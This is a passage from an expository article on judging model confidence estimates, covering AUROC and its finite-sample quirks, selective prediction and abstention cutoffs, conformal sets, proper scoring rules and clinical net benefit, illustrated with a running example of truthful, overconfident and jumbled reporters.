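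*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) states that the criticism applies only when the decision on each case depends on just that case's score and the cutoff. It doesn't apply to a user who checks a fixed share of the answers, starting with the least confident, because whether an answer falls in that share depends on the other scores. Hand himself gives AUROC a direct meaning for such users. If every share from none to all is equally likely, the user catches on average a fraction (1 − A)/2 + A · AUROC of the wrong answers. That is 71% with the truthful reporter's order, compared with 50% with a random order.

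The dispute also gives no reason to prefer true probabilities to a correct order. H, too, depends only on the order of the scores and the overall accuracy, so the overconfident reporter would get the same H as the truthful one.

### When the honest order loses

The proof that sorting by success probability is best assumes a large population of cases. Actual tests have a limited number, and Byrne found that a forecaster can sometimes expect a higher AUROC on such tests by reporting a false order.

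His simplest example has four events. With probability 1/2, the first two happen and the others don't. With probability 7/16, only the third happens, and with probability 1/16, only the fourth. The honest order puts the first two events, each with probability 1/2, ahead of the third, and its expected AUROC is 0.646. Moving the third event to the top raises it to 0.688.

The false order has a higher expected AUROC than the honest one because AUROC divides the number of correctly ordered pairs by the total number of pairs. Each pair consists of an event that happened and one that didn't. When the first two events happen, there are four pairs, so each counts for a quarter. When only the third happens, there are three, so each counts for a third. Moving the third event above the first two loses two correctly ordered pairs in the first case and gains two in the second. The first case is more likely,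 but each pair counts for enough more in the second to raise the expected score. If the grader counts correctly ordered pairs without dividing, the honest order has the highest expected score.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, find a similar pattern for nDCG, which scores search results and recommendations by how close relevant items are to the top. Without ties, the raw score is proper for the order, but the normalized version may not be.

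In a less contrived example, a forecaster has to rank 100 events, ten of which share some feature, and is unsure which of two models is right. The first model gives those ten a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.5, while the second gives them 0.95 and the others 0.90. The averages are 0.675 and 0.70, so ranking by average probability puts the ten last. But that ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.496, compared with 0.504 if the ten come first. If the second model is right, nearly all the events happen, so there are few pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, and each pair counts for more.

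Byrne proved that the honest order is best if the outcomes are independent or if the forecaster knows in advance how many events will happen. He considers independence unrealistic, since learning some outcomes usually changes a forecaster's view of the others. The problem is much less serious when a model's confidence function is fixed and the test questions are drawn at random. He shows that the expected AUROC on the test then increases linearly with the AUROC in the whole population, which the true order maximizes.

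A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next report can distort the AUROC far more. The forecaster can choose every new number below the numbers given to all past events that happened and above those given to all past events that didn't. The two groups then stay separate whatever happens next, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even if the forecaster knows nothing about the upcoming events. The Brier and log scores don't have this weakness, because they compare each report with its own outcome.

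Blanche and colleagues found another failure in medicine, where researchers often judge predictions such as ten-year mortality risk by the *c-index*, the chance that, of two patients, the one who dies first had the higher predicted risk. In their constructed example, a hypothetical marker affects when the event happens but not its chance of happening within the period of interest, so every patient has the same true risk. The true risks get a c-index of 50%, but a misspecified model that ranks patients by the marker gets 61.9%.

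The c-index measures how well predictions order patients' death times, but the prediction here is about death within a fixed period. Blanche and colleagues recommend an AUROC that compares patients who died within the period with those who survived it, and they prove that the true risks always maximize it. On five medical data sets, the two measures differed by up to 14 percentage points for the same five-year predictions. Confidence in an answer avoids this mismatch as long as it is tested against whether the answer is right, since that is the event it refers to.

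## Which uses need only the order?

In *selective prediction*, a model answers when its confidence passes a cutoff and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. The cutoff only divides the cases into two groups, so two models that rank the cases identically can always produce the same division with suitable cutoffs, even if their confidence values differ.

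### Three goals, one kind of rule

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares three goals a user might have. Chow (1970) sets a fixed penalty for abstaining and minimizes the average penalty. The penalty for abstaining can be hard to choose, for instance when mistakes harm patients and referrals take up doctors' time. Pietraszek (2005) proposed two goals that don't require one. A user can cap the error rate among the answers and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate.

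The best rule has the same form in all three cases. The *conditional risk* r(x) is the expected loss from answering on input x. If all mistakes count equally, r(x) is 1 − p(x), the chance that the answer is wrong. The model should answer when r(x) is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above. For inputs exactly at the cutoff, it may have to choose at random whether to answer. The goal determines only the cutoff and the probability of answering at the cutoff. Franc and colleagues prove this for the best possible classifier, but the rule is also the best way to select among the answers of any other classifier.

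In the running example, the four equally common kinds of question have risks of 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.75. A mistake costs 1.

| Goal | Cutoff on risk | Questions answered | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, if abstaining costs 0.30 | 0.30 | Two easiest kinds | 50% | 12.5% |
| At most 10% errors | 0.20 | Easiest kind and half of the next | 37.5% | 10% |
| At least half answered | Between 0.20 and 0.40 | Two easiest kinds | 50% | 12.5% |

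With the 10% cap, the model answers some questions that it has a 20% chance of getting wrong, because the cap applies to the average error rate and the easiest questions have an error rate of only 5%. Answering all of the riskier questions would raise the average to 12.5%, so the model answers a random half of them.

### Why swapping leads to a cutoff

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind and the model must answer 200 of the 400. If it answers a question with a risk of 0.40 and declines one with a risk of 0.20, swapping the two lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.20 while keeping the number of answers at 200. The same swap improves any selection in which an answered question is riskier than a declined one. Once no such pair remains, a single cutoff separates the answered questions from the declined ones.

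*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives a version of the proof that works for any population of cases. Let a*(x) be the probability of answering input x under the cutoff rule, with cutoff β, and let a(x) be the probability under any other rule with the same coverage. Then for every input

(r(x) − β)(a(x) − a*(x)) ≥ 0

Below the cutoff, a*(x) is 1, so neither factor can be positive. Above it, a*(x) is 0, so neither can be negative. When we average over all inputs, the terms with β cancel because the two rules have the same coverage. The remaining terms show that the other rule makes at least as many mistakes as the cutoff rule.

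The same proof shows that extra information can't raise the lowest achievable error rate at a given coverage, although it may not lower it either. The reporter who could tell only the two easier kinds of question from the two harder ones has a worse Brier score than the truthful reporter, but both have a 12.5% error rate when answering half the questions. If they answer only a quarter of the questions, the missing information raises the error rate from 5% to 12.5%.

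*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) extends the theorem to systems that rank items and may decline to say which of two should come first. The best policy is again to decline the pairs with the highest conditional risk.

### A score that preserves the order

The cutoff rule uses r(x) only to sort the inputs. Franc and colleagues therefore define a *proper uncertainty score* as any function s for which

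if r(x) < r(x′), then s(x) < s(x′)

Replacing r(x) with s(x) and adjusting the cutoff gives an equally good selection. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this is the ordering condition reversed, with uncertainty in place of confidence. "Proper" means something different here than in "proper scoring rule". The overconfident reporter's numbers, subtracted from 1, are a proper uncertainty score, although every proper scoring rule penalizes them.

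When the model has to answer half the questions, the truthful and overconfident reporters both pick the two easiest kinds, and 12.5% of the answers are wrong. The jumbled reporter is perfectly calibrated but picks the two middle kinds, and 30% of the answers are wrong.

Abstaining can raise accuracy even when the order is poor. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) shows that it does so exactly when being right and being kept are positively correlated, and that the gain equals their covariance divided by the coverage. When half the answers are kept using the jumbled reporter's order, the covariance is 0.025, so accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, from 65% to 70%. The correct order raises it by 22.5 points.

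### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the error rate among the answered questions at every possible coverage. One can draw it from test results by sorting the answers from most to least confident and calculating the error rate for the first answer, the first two, and so on. The average of these error rates is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, where lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the error rate a user can expect after choosing the coverage at random.

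| Reporter | Errors at 25% coverage | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 5% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 35% | 0.153 |
| Overconfident | 5% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 35% | 0.153 |
| Jumbled | 30% | 30% | 33.3% | 35% | 0.315 |
| Base-rate | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0.350 |

A strictly increasing transformation of the confidences leaves the answers in the same order, so it changes neither the curve nor its area. Recalibrating with such a function therefore can't improve abstention at a fixed coverage.

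*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula in which confidence matters only through rank. On a large test, AURC is a weighted average of the losses, and an answer a fraction u of the way down the ranking has weight −ln u. A mistake at the 1% mark has a weight of 4.6, one in the middle has 0.69, and one at the 90% mark has 0.11. Zhou and colleagues object that these weights are extreme for the most confident answers, whose relative order often means little.

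AURC also depends on how often the model is right, so a more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if it orders its answers worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares each model with a hypothetical one that has the same accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the running example, that hypothetical model would have an AURC of 0.070. The truthful reporter has a higher AURC, but not because of any mistake in the order. To isolate such mistakes, Rabanser and Papernot define *ranking error* as the average success probability of the best possible selection minus that of the actual selection. At half coverage, the truthful reporter's ranking error is zero and the jumbled reporter's is 17.5 percentage points.

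A model can also learn the order directly. Franc and colleagues tried two ways of training an uncertainty score for a finished classifier. The first trains the score to predict each answer's loss by minimizing the squared error, so the ideal score equals the conditional risk, which is the expected loss given the input. The second weights each mistake by the share of cases that the score ranks as no more certain, and the ideal score only has to put the cases in the right order. In their experiments, scores trained the second way consistently beat common baselines, such as the largest class probability.

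### Referring Pap smears to a specialist

A medical screening program could use a model to clear the cases it classifies with high confidence and leave the rest to a specialist. Albzour and Lam (2026) tested this in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, using two small image models to classify 917 images of single cells as normal or abnormal. They compared the better model with an ensemble that averaged both models' probabilities in five-fold cross-validation.

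| Measure | Better single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC, average over five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first mistake | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |

The ensemble's confidence estimates were worse calibrated but much better ordered. Its AURC was lower in all five folds, while the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Albzour and Lam suggest that averaging pulls confidences toward the middle, which hurts calibration but also suppresses the confident mistakes that only one of the models makes.

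The coverage before the first mistake is the most striking figure but also the most fragile, because it depends on a single image. The single model made its most confident mistake after about 168 correct answers, and its coverage might have been far higher without that image. Albzour and Lam also used the test labels to find where the first mistakes occurred, so they don't present those points as cutoffs that a clinic could use. The consistent difference in AURC is better evidence, though still limited, because it comes from five overlapping folds of a small data set.

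The ensemble missed more abnormal cells, which is the worse mistake in cancer screening, but AURC counts a missed abnormal cell the same as a false alarm. The data set also has almost three abnormal cells for every normal one, whereas most cells in a real screening program are normal.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Setting the cutoff requires different information for each of the three goals. For a minimum coverage, past confidences are enough, without knowing which past answers were right. If the model should answer half the questions, for example, the cutoff is the median confidence.

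Keeping errors under a cap requires more than the order. The overconfident reporter's confidence averages 95%, so a user with a 10% cap would expect only 5% errors, let it answer everything, and get 35% errors. The user can't detect this problem from the order, which is compatible with any overall error rate. If the confidence were truthful, the user could calculate the cutoff from the numbers alone; otherwise, someone has to mark a sample of answers as right or wrong.

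Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to use such a sample to choose a cutoff with a guarantee on the error rate above it. The sample error rate above a cutoff may be low by luck, so the method requires a margin. For example, if 59 randomly chosen answers above a fixed cutoff are all correct, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such answers are wrong, because a 5% error rate would produce 59 correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. A method that tries several cutoffs needs a stricter test for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers a single target chosen in advance.

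How many cases a model can answer under a cap on errors depends heavily on the order. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures of uncertainty on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina. For macular degeneration, with errors capped at 5%, one model could answer 4.7% of cases when they were sorted by its ordinary confidence. It could answer 57.3% when its predictions were averaged over 20 altered versions of each image and the cases were sorted by how much those predictions varied. Averaging also changed some of the answers, so the order may not explain the whole gain. For diabetic retinopathy, none of the three models could answer more than 6% of cases with any method.

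The fixed-cost goal appears to need true probabilities the most, because the cost of abstaining sets the cutoff. If abstaining costs 0.30, the model should answer when its probability of success is above 0.70.

| Reporter and cutoff | Questions answered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, 0.70 | Two easiest kinds | 0.21 |
| Overconfident, 0.70 | All | 0.35 |
| Overconfident, 0.96 | Two easiest kinds | 0.21 |
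| Never answer | None | 0.30 |

With the theoretical cutoff, the overconfident reporter does worse than a model that never answers. But a user with labelled cases could try several cutoffs, find that 0.96 gives the lowest average loss, and do as well as with truthful confidence. If the loss function changes, the user has to search again but can reuse the same labelled cases.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. Separate cutoffs can partly correct the order of the estimates as well as their scale. If a model is overconfident about only one class, its answers in that class rank too high among the rest, and a stricter cutoff for that class partly compensates.

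*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) shows how much the cutoff can matter. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether a model's answers about images were correct, and it ordered them well, with an AUROC of 0.904. With the default cutoff of 0.5, the model withheld 1,148 correct answers. With a cutoff chosen on held-out data to lose at most 0.5% of correct answers, it withheld ten, but the share of cases where it rightly abstained fell from 95% to 58%. The order was the same both times, so it wasn't enough to decide between these trade-offs.

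### A fixed number of reviews

Many organizations can check only a limited number of cases. If all the cases are available at once, they need no cutoff and can start with the least confident answer and stop when they reach their limit. In the running example, 140 of the 400 answers are wrong on average. Suppose a team can check 100 answers. With the truthful or the overconfident reporter's order, it checks the hardest kind of question and finds 75 of the mistakes. With the jumbled reporter's order, it finds 40, hardly more than the 35 it would find by checking at random.

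If cases arrive one at a time, the team has to set the cutoff from earlier scores. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, simulated this for Android malware detection, where security analysts can examine only a small fraction of incoming apps. Each classifier could refer a monthly quota of 50 to 400 apps. Herzog and colleagues set the cutoff from the previous six months' scores, without using labels. They tested ten classifiers and four versions of an older rejection method over 30 months.

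The results were discouraging for review by confidence. The method that detected malware best never had the most reliable order, whatever the budget. For most classifiers, abstaining lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are right. A lower F1 doesn't prove that the order was bad, because it can also fall if the referred apps include much of the malware. The risk-coverage results are more direct evidence about the order. One method, CADE, relies on the assumption that mistakes occur on apps unlike those in its training data. But its mistakes were concentrated among the apps it scored as familiar, so analysts who followed its order would have reviewed the wrong apps.

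### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction is a way to give a set of possible answers instead of declining to answer. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right one, say 90% of the time. In this field "coverage" means that percentage, not the share of cases answered. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
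2. Calculate the score of the correct label for each of a number of held-out cases, say 99.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these scores as the cutoff.
4. For a new input, list every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability. The precise requirement is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the cases wouldn't change how likely the data are.

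This argument doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. As *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation* (2026) notes, a strictly increasing transformation chosen independently of the data does not change the sets, because the cutoff moves along with the scores. Even random scores give a valid guarantee, as *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) points out, but the sets are large. With ten possible labels, each label's random score would fall below the cutoff about 90% of the time, so the average set would contain about nine labels.

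A better score therefore makes the sets smaller, not more valid. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) says that scores from a more accurate model give smaller and more informative sets. The swapping argument shows that the smallest sets that include the correct label 90% of the time are made up of the combinations of input and label with the highest conditional probability. Only the order of these probabilities matters, but it has to be correct across different inputs as well as among the labels for one input.

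Jebeli and colleagues applied the procedure to their retinal models, some of which were very poorly calibrated, including one with an ECE of 0.35 for macular degeneration. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the correct diagnosis in about 86% to 95% of cases across the models, diseases and methods. The researchers didn't systematically measure set size, which matters a great deal when there are only two possible labels, because a set with both "healthy" and "diseased" is always correct but gives a doctor no information.

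Conformal sets can support some decisions without any probabilities. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) shows that if a decision is safe for every outcome in the set, the set's coverage guarantee also applies to the decision's safety. If each patient received a treatment that is safe for every diagnosis in their 90% set, the treatment would be safe for at least 90% of patients. That figure is an average across patients and may not hold for a particular patient or group. It is also an average over possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out cases, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 9,999 by about 0.3.

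### When new cases differ from old ones

A cutoff chosen from past cases works as planned only if new cases resemble the past ones. Suppose the hardest of four equally common kinds of question grows from a quarter of all questions to three quarters, and the other three kinds split the rest equally. If the model keeps its old cutoff, it still gets 12.5% of its answers wrong, but it answers only 17% of the questions instead of half. If it lowers the cutoff to keep answering half, its error rate rises to 48%. The confidences are in the correct order throughout, but no cutoff can preserve both the share of questions answered and the error rate.

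The order may also get worse when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs, and on tissue images from a different hospital than the ones in the training data. The more the new images differed from the old, the further the classifiers' ordering was from perfect. Correct probabilities on the old data would not prevent this, because a model that has learned the right probabilities for one hospital can have the wrong ones for another.

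Confidence estimates that are correctly ordered within each model can also be out of order when someone combines cases from several models. Suppose two models answer the same four kinds of question equally well, but one has truthful confidence and the other has the overconfident reporter's. Each model's estimates are in the correct order. If a user merges their answers and keeps the more confident half, that half includes three of the overconfident model's four kinds of question and only the easiest of the truthful model's. Its error rate is 17.5%, compared with 12.5% if the user had kept the more confident half of each model's answers.

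Something similar may have happened in the Pap smear study, where each fold had its own model and its own temperature for rescaling the confidences. The single model's AURC averaged 0.0045 within the folds but was 0.0072 when Albzour and Lam combined the folds. An increasing transformation is sure to preserve the ranking only if it is the same for every case, so a team that reviews cases from several models needs their confidences on a common scale.

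## Which uses need the probability itself?

Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. More generally, if a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, the model should answer when

p > L / (G + L)

Anyone who knows the stakes can calculate this cutoff without labelled cases. But the cutoff is a probability of being right, so it works only if the confidence is on the same scale.

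The table shows what four reporters from the running example earn per question if the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the cutoff. A right answer always gains 1.

| Reporter | A mistake loses 1 (cutoff 0.50) | Loses 2 (0.67) | Loses 3 (0.75) | Loses 5 (0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Jumbled | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
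| Overconfident | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.40 | −1.10 |

When a mistake loses 3, the truthful reporter answers only the two easiest kinds of question and earns 0.25. The base-rate reporter always reports 0.65, which is below the cutoff of 0.75, so it abstains and earns nothing. The overconfident reporter ranks the four kinds of question perfectly, but all its estimates are above the cutoff, so it answers everything and loses 0.40.

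A user can again use labelled cases to find a better cutoff for the overconfident numbers, but that cutoff is right only for the stakes it was chosen for. A user who found the right cutoff for every possible stake would have recovered the success probability for each confidence value.

### A proper score adds up the losses of many users

To compare users with different stakes, rescale each user's two possible losses so that they add up to 1. A user with cutoff t then loses t by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − t by rejecting a right one. For the cutoff of 0.75, the losses are 0.75 and 0.25. If the user acts only when the confidence c is above t, the loss is

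- 1 − t if the answer is right and c is not above t
- t if the answer is wrong and c is above t
- 0 otherwise

We write this loss as L_t(c, y), where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule because the true probability always leads to the best decision, but it isn't strictly proper because every confidence on the same side of t leads to the same decision.

In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that proper scores for yes-or-no events, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, are weighted sums of these losses over all cutoffs. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write the result compactly:

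S(c, y) = ∫ w(t) · L_t(c, y) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The weight w(t) is never negative. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. For example, if the answer is right, only users with cutoffs above c lose anything, and their total weighted loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from c to 1, which is (1 − c)². A weight of 1/[t(1 − t)] gives the log score.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that the representation follows from a general fact about concave curves. The entropy of L_t rises in a straight line to a peak at t, then falls in a straight line. Any concave curve that is zero at both ends is a weighted sum of such curves, and the weight at t measures how sharply it bends there.

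This links a bad Brier score to the losses of users who act on the reported probabilities. On the hardest kind of question, the overconfident reporter says 0.90 when the true probability is 0.25. Users with cutoffs above 0.90 or below 0.25 make the same decision as they would if they knew the true probability. A user with a cutoff t between those values acts when they shouldn't, and loses t − 0.25 on average. Integrating these losses over all cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.90, with a weight of 2, gives 0.65², or about 0.42, which is the extra Brier penalty on those questions.

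The philosopher Ben Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight as the chance of facing a decision with that cutoff, multiplied by the stakes. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her loss from carrying one is 1 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, and her loss from getting wet is 4. She should take it if her probability of rain is above 2/5. If she doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, she can judge her probability by the average loss she expects from acting on it, and that average is a proper score.

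The choice between proper scores then depends on which decisions someone expects to face. The Brier score suits a person who will be offered a bet at a random price, with every price equally likely. The log score puts more weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1. In Levinstein's example, whether the chance of his house burning down is 0.01 or 0.0001 matters a great deal for buying insurance. Even there the log score doesn't fit perfectly, since chances of one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same decision.

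Plaud and colleagues use the same idea to score models whose probabilities are hidden. For each test case, they draw a random cutoff, find out only whether the hidden probability is above it, and calculate the weighted loss. The average loss is an unbiased estimate of the proper score. It is noisier than an estimate from the full probabilities, but for the Brier score the extra variance is at most 1/(3n), where n is the number of test cases.

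A user with one known cutoff only needs to know which side of it the probability is on. With a cutoff of 0.75, a reporter who says 0.80, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20 for the four kinds of question earns as much as the truthful reporter. These numbers are neither calibrated nor correctly ordered, but each is on the right side of 0.75. Strict properness matters when the same forecast has to serve people whose cutoffs could be anywhere.

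### Calibrated forecasts are safe to act on

The base-rate reporter and the jumbled reporter never lose money in the table, although both fail the ordering condition. Both are calibrated, so when a stated confidence is above the user's cutoff, the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence is also above the cutoff, and acting on all of them is profitable on average.

A good Brier score gives no such protection. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes an event that happens on half of all days and a forecaster who says 0 or 1 each day and is right four times in five. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. Suppose a user must bet every day. A bet that the event will happen wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet that it won't happen wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. A user who trusts the constant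 0.5 always bets on the event and earns 0.40 a day on average, but one who trusts the forecaster earns 0.30.

The difference comes from the days when the forecast is 0. The event happens on 20% of those days, so the user should bet on it, since the bet is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%. If the forecaster said 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the user would always bet on the event and earn 0.40.

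Kleinberg and colleagues define the *U-calibration error* as the most that any user with bounded stakes could lose by following the forecasts instead of the event's overall frequency. They prove that it is at most four times the ordinary calibration error, so if a forecaster has almost no calibration error, no such user can lose much by following the forecasts instead of the overall frequency.

Calibration isn't necessary for this kind of safety. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.5 for an event that happens half the time, then moves each forecast toward the actual outcome by a different tiny amount. Every forecast is unique, so the event's frequency at each forecast value is either 0 or 1, and the measured calibration error is almost 0.5 per forecast. But no user with bounded stakes does appreciably worse than with the original forecasts.

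In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) use a more demanding comparison, regret, which is what a user could have earned with the best action for each forecast value minus what the user earns by taking the forecasts at face value. At the cutoff of 0.75, the overconfident reporter's regret is 0.65, because its user loses 0.40 but could have earned 0.25 by abstaining at forecasts of 0.95 and 0.90. Foster and Hart prove that regret equals the forecaster's reliability under the proper score that the user's stakes define, and that if reliability under the Brier score shrinks to zero, it does so under every bounded proper score. A forecasting method is therefore calibrated in the long run exactly when no user with bounded stakes has any regret.

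Calibration protects users from a forecast's errors, but a user with no regret can still do poorly if the forecast leaves out information. At the 0.75 cutoff, the jumbled reporter's user earns nothing but has no regret, because neither of the reporter's two groups is worth answering as a whole. The truthful reporter's user earns 0.25 from the same questions by separating cases that the jumbled reporter puts together.

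With more than two outcomes, forecasts can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still leave some users with large losses, as Kleinberg and colleagues show by constructing such forecasts. Full calibration would mean checking every combination of probabilities, which takes an impractical amount of data when there are many outcomes. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed *decision calibration*, which requires that the losses users calculate from the forecasts match the losses they actually incur, for all users who choose among a limited number of actions. It needs far less data than full calibration and still lets those users choose as if the forecasts were right.

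### Risk models in medicine

Doctors often offer a treatment when a patient's predicted risk is above some cutoff R. Medical statisticians measure the value of this policy by its *net benefit*:

share of all patients who are treated and have the condition − R/(1 − R) × share who are treated and don't

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. The earnings in the first table are also net benefits, where right answers correspond to patients who have the condition.

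*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the measure with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often choose advanced over conservative surgery when the estimated risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer.

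In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. But no predicted risk would exceed 1%, so no one would get advanced surgery and the net benefit would be zero. Giving all the women advanced surgery without using a model would have a net benefit of 0.43.

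Clinicians in different countries gave cutoffs for this decision ranging from 5% to 40%. The cutoff can also depend on how the patient weighs the consequences. A published risk estimate has to be accurate across that whole range, but its accuracy above 40% hardly matters for the choice of surgery.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, examined how different kinds of miscalibration affect net benefit. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes two ways in which wrong risks can make a model worse than no model:

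- Overestimated risks can make it worse than treating nobody, if the cutoff is above the overall event rate.
- Underestimated risks can make it worse than treating everybody, if the cutoff is below the event rate.

The overconfident reporter is an example of the first, because its model is right 65% of the time and the cutoff is 0.75. ADNEX with its risks divided by 100 is an example of the second.

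Predicted risks that are too close to the average can't do this kind of harm. Suppose the event rate is 20%, the cutoff is 30%, and every predicted risk lies between 20% and the patient's true risk. Any patient with a predicted risk above 30% then has a true risk at least as high, so everyone who gets the treatment should have it. The model may miss patients who would benefit, but it does no worse than treating nobody. By the same reasoning, when the cutoff is below the event rate, the model does no worse than treating everyone. For a decision with a fixed default, exaggerating the differences between patients is therefore more dangerous than understating them.

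A single agreed cutoff again requires less. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, discuss US guidelines from 2013 that recommended statins for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. That cutoff implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not. There is evidence that the official risk calculator substantially overestimated risk, so doctors who followed the guidelines would have treated too many people.

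Mishra and colleagues prove that when a risk score ranks patients correctly, rescaling it can't raise its net benefit at a given cutoff if and only if the score is calibrated at that cutoff. With a 7.5% cutoff for statins, patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% should actually have a risk of 7.5%. As long as patients are still ranked correctly, the treatment decision is the same whether a predicted 30% is really 30% or 20%, though the difference could matter to a patient who wants to know how worried to be.

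Miscalibration also matters less for choosing between models than for using them. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration in some patient groups lowered net benefit but had little effect on the difference in net benefit between models with similar miscalibration.

In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues call for evidence of both correct ordering and calibration. They checked 32 performance measures for two qualities. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures had both qualities, 14 had one, and only the F1 score had neither. They recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of cutoffs, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition.

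They also reject the partial area under the ROC curve as a way to account for how serious each kind of error is. Requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers doesn't specify how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, because the same requirement can imply very different risk cutoffs, depending on how common the disease is and how well the model separates patients.

### Adding, combining and comparing probabilities

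Some uses need the probability itself even though nobody compares it with a cutoff. To predict how many of 400 answers will be wrong, someone can add up the stated chances of error. The truthful reporter's total is 140, which is correct on average, while the overconfident reporter's is 19. This use needs only the weakest form of calibration, in which average confidence matches overall accuracy, so the base-rate and jumbled reporters also predict 140.

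When some mistakes cause larger losses than others, correctly ordered confidence isn't enough to decide which answers to check first. A team that can check only some of the answers should start with those where the chance of error times the loss is highest. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 2 on the easiest kind of question and 1 on the hardest. The expected losses are 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the team should check the hardest kind first. Now suppose a reporter puts the two kinds in the correct order but gives confidences that are far too low, 0.04 for the easiest and 0.01 for the hardest. The expected losses calculated from these are 0.96 × 2 = 1.92 and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the team wrongly checks the easiest kind first.

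Even if costs don't vary, the right order can depend on how the user measures loss. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows this for classifiers that may decline some cases. Suppose one case has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. The second has a lower chance of error when the model predicts the most likely class, but a higher expected loss under the log score (1.00 against 0.69). A user who counts mistakes should decline the first case, while one who grades the whole forecast by the log score should decline the second, so a single ranking can't serve both users.

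Combining confidence with other evidence can also reverse a correct order. Suppose an independent checker passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on every kind of question. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3 (0.9/0.3), and a fail divides them by 7 (0.7/0.1).

| Answer | Starting from the truthful number | Starting from the overconfident number |
|---|---|---|
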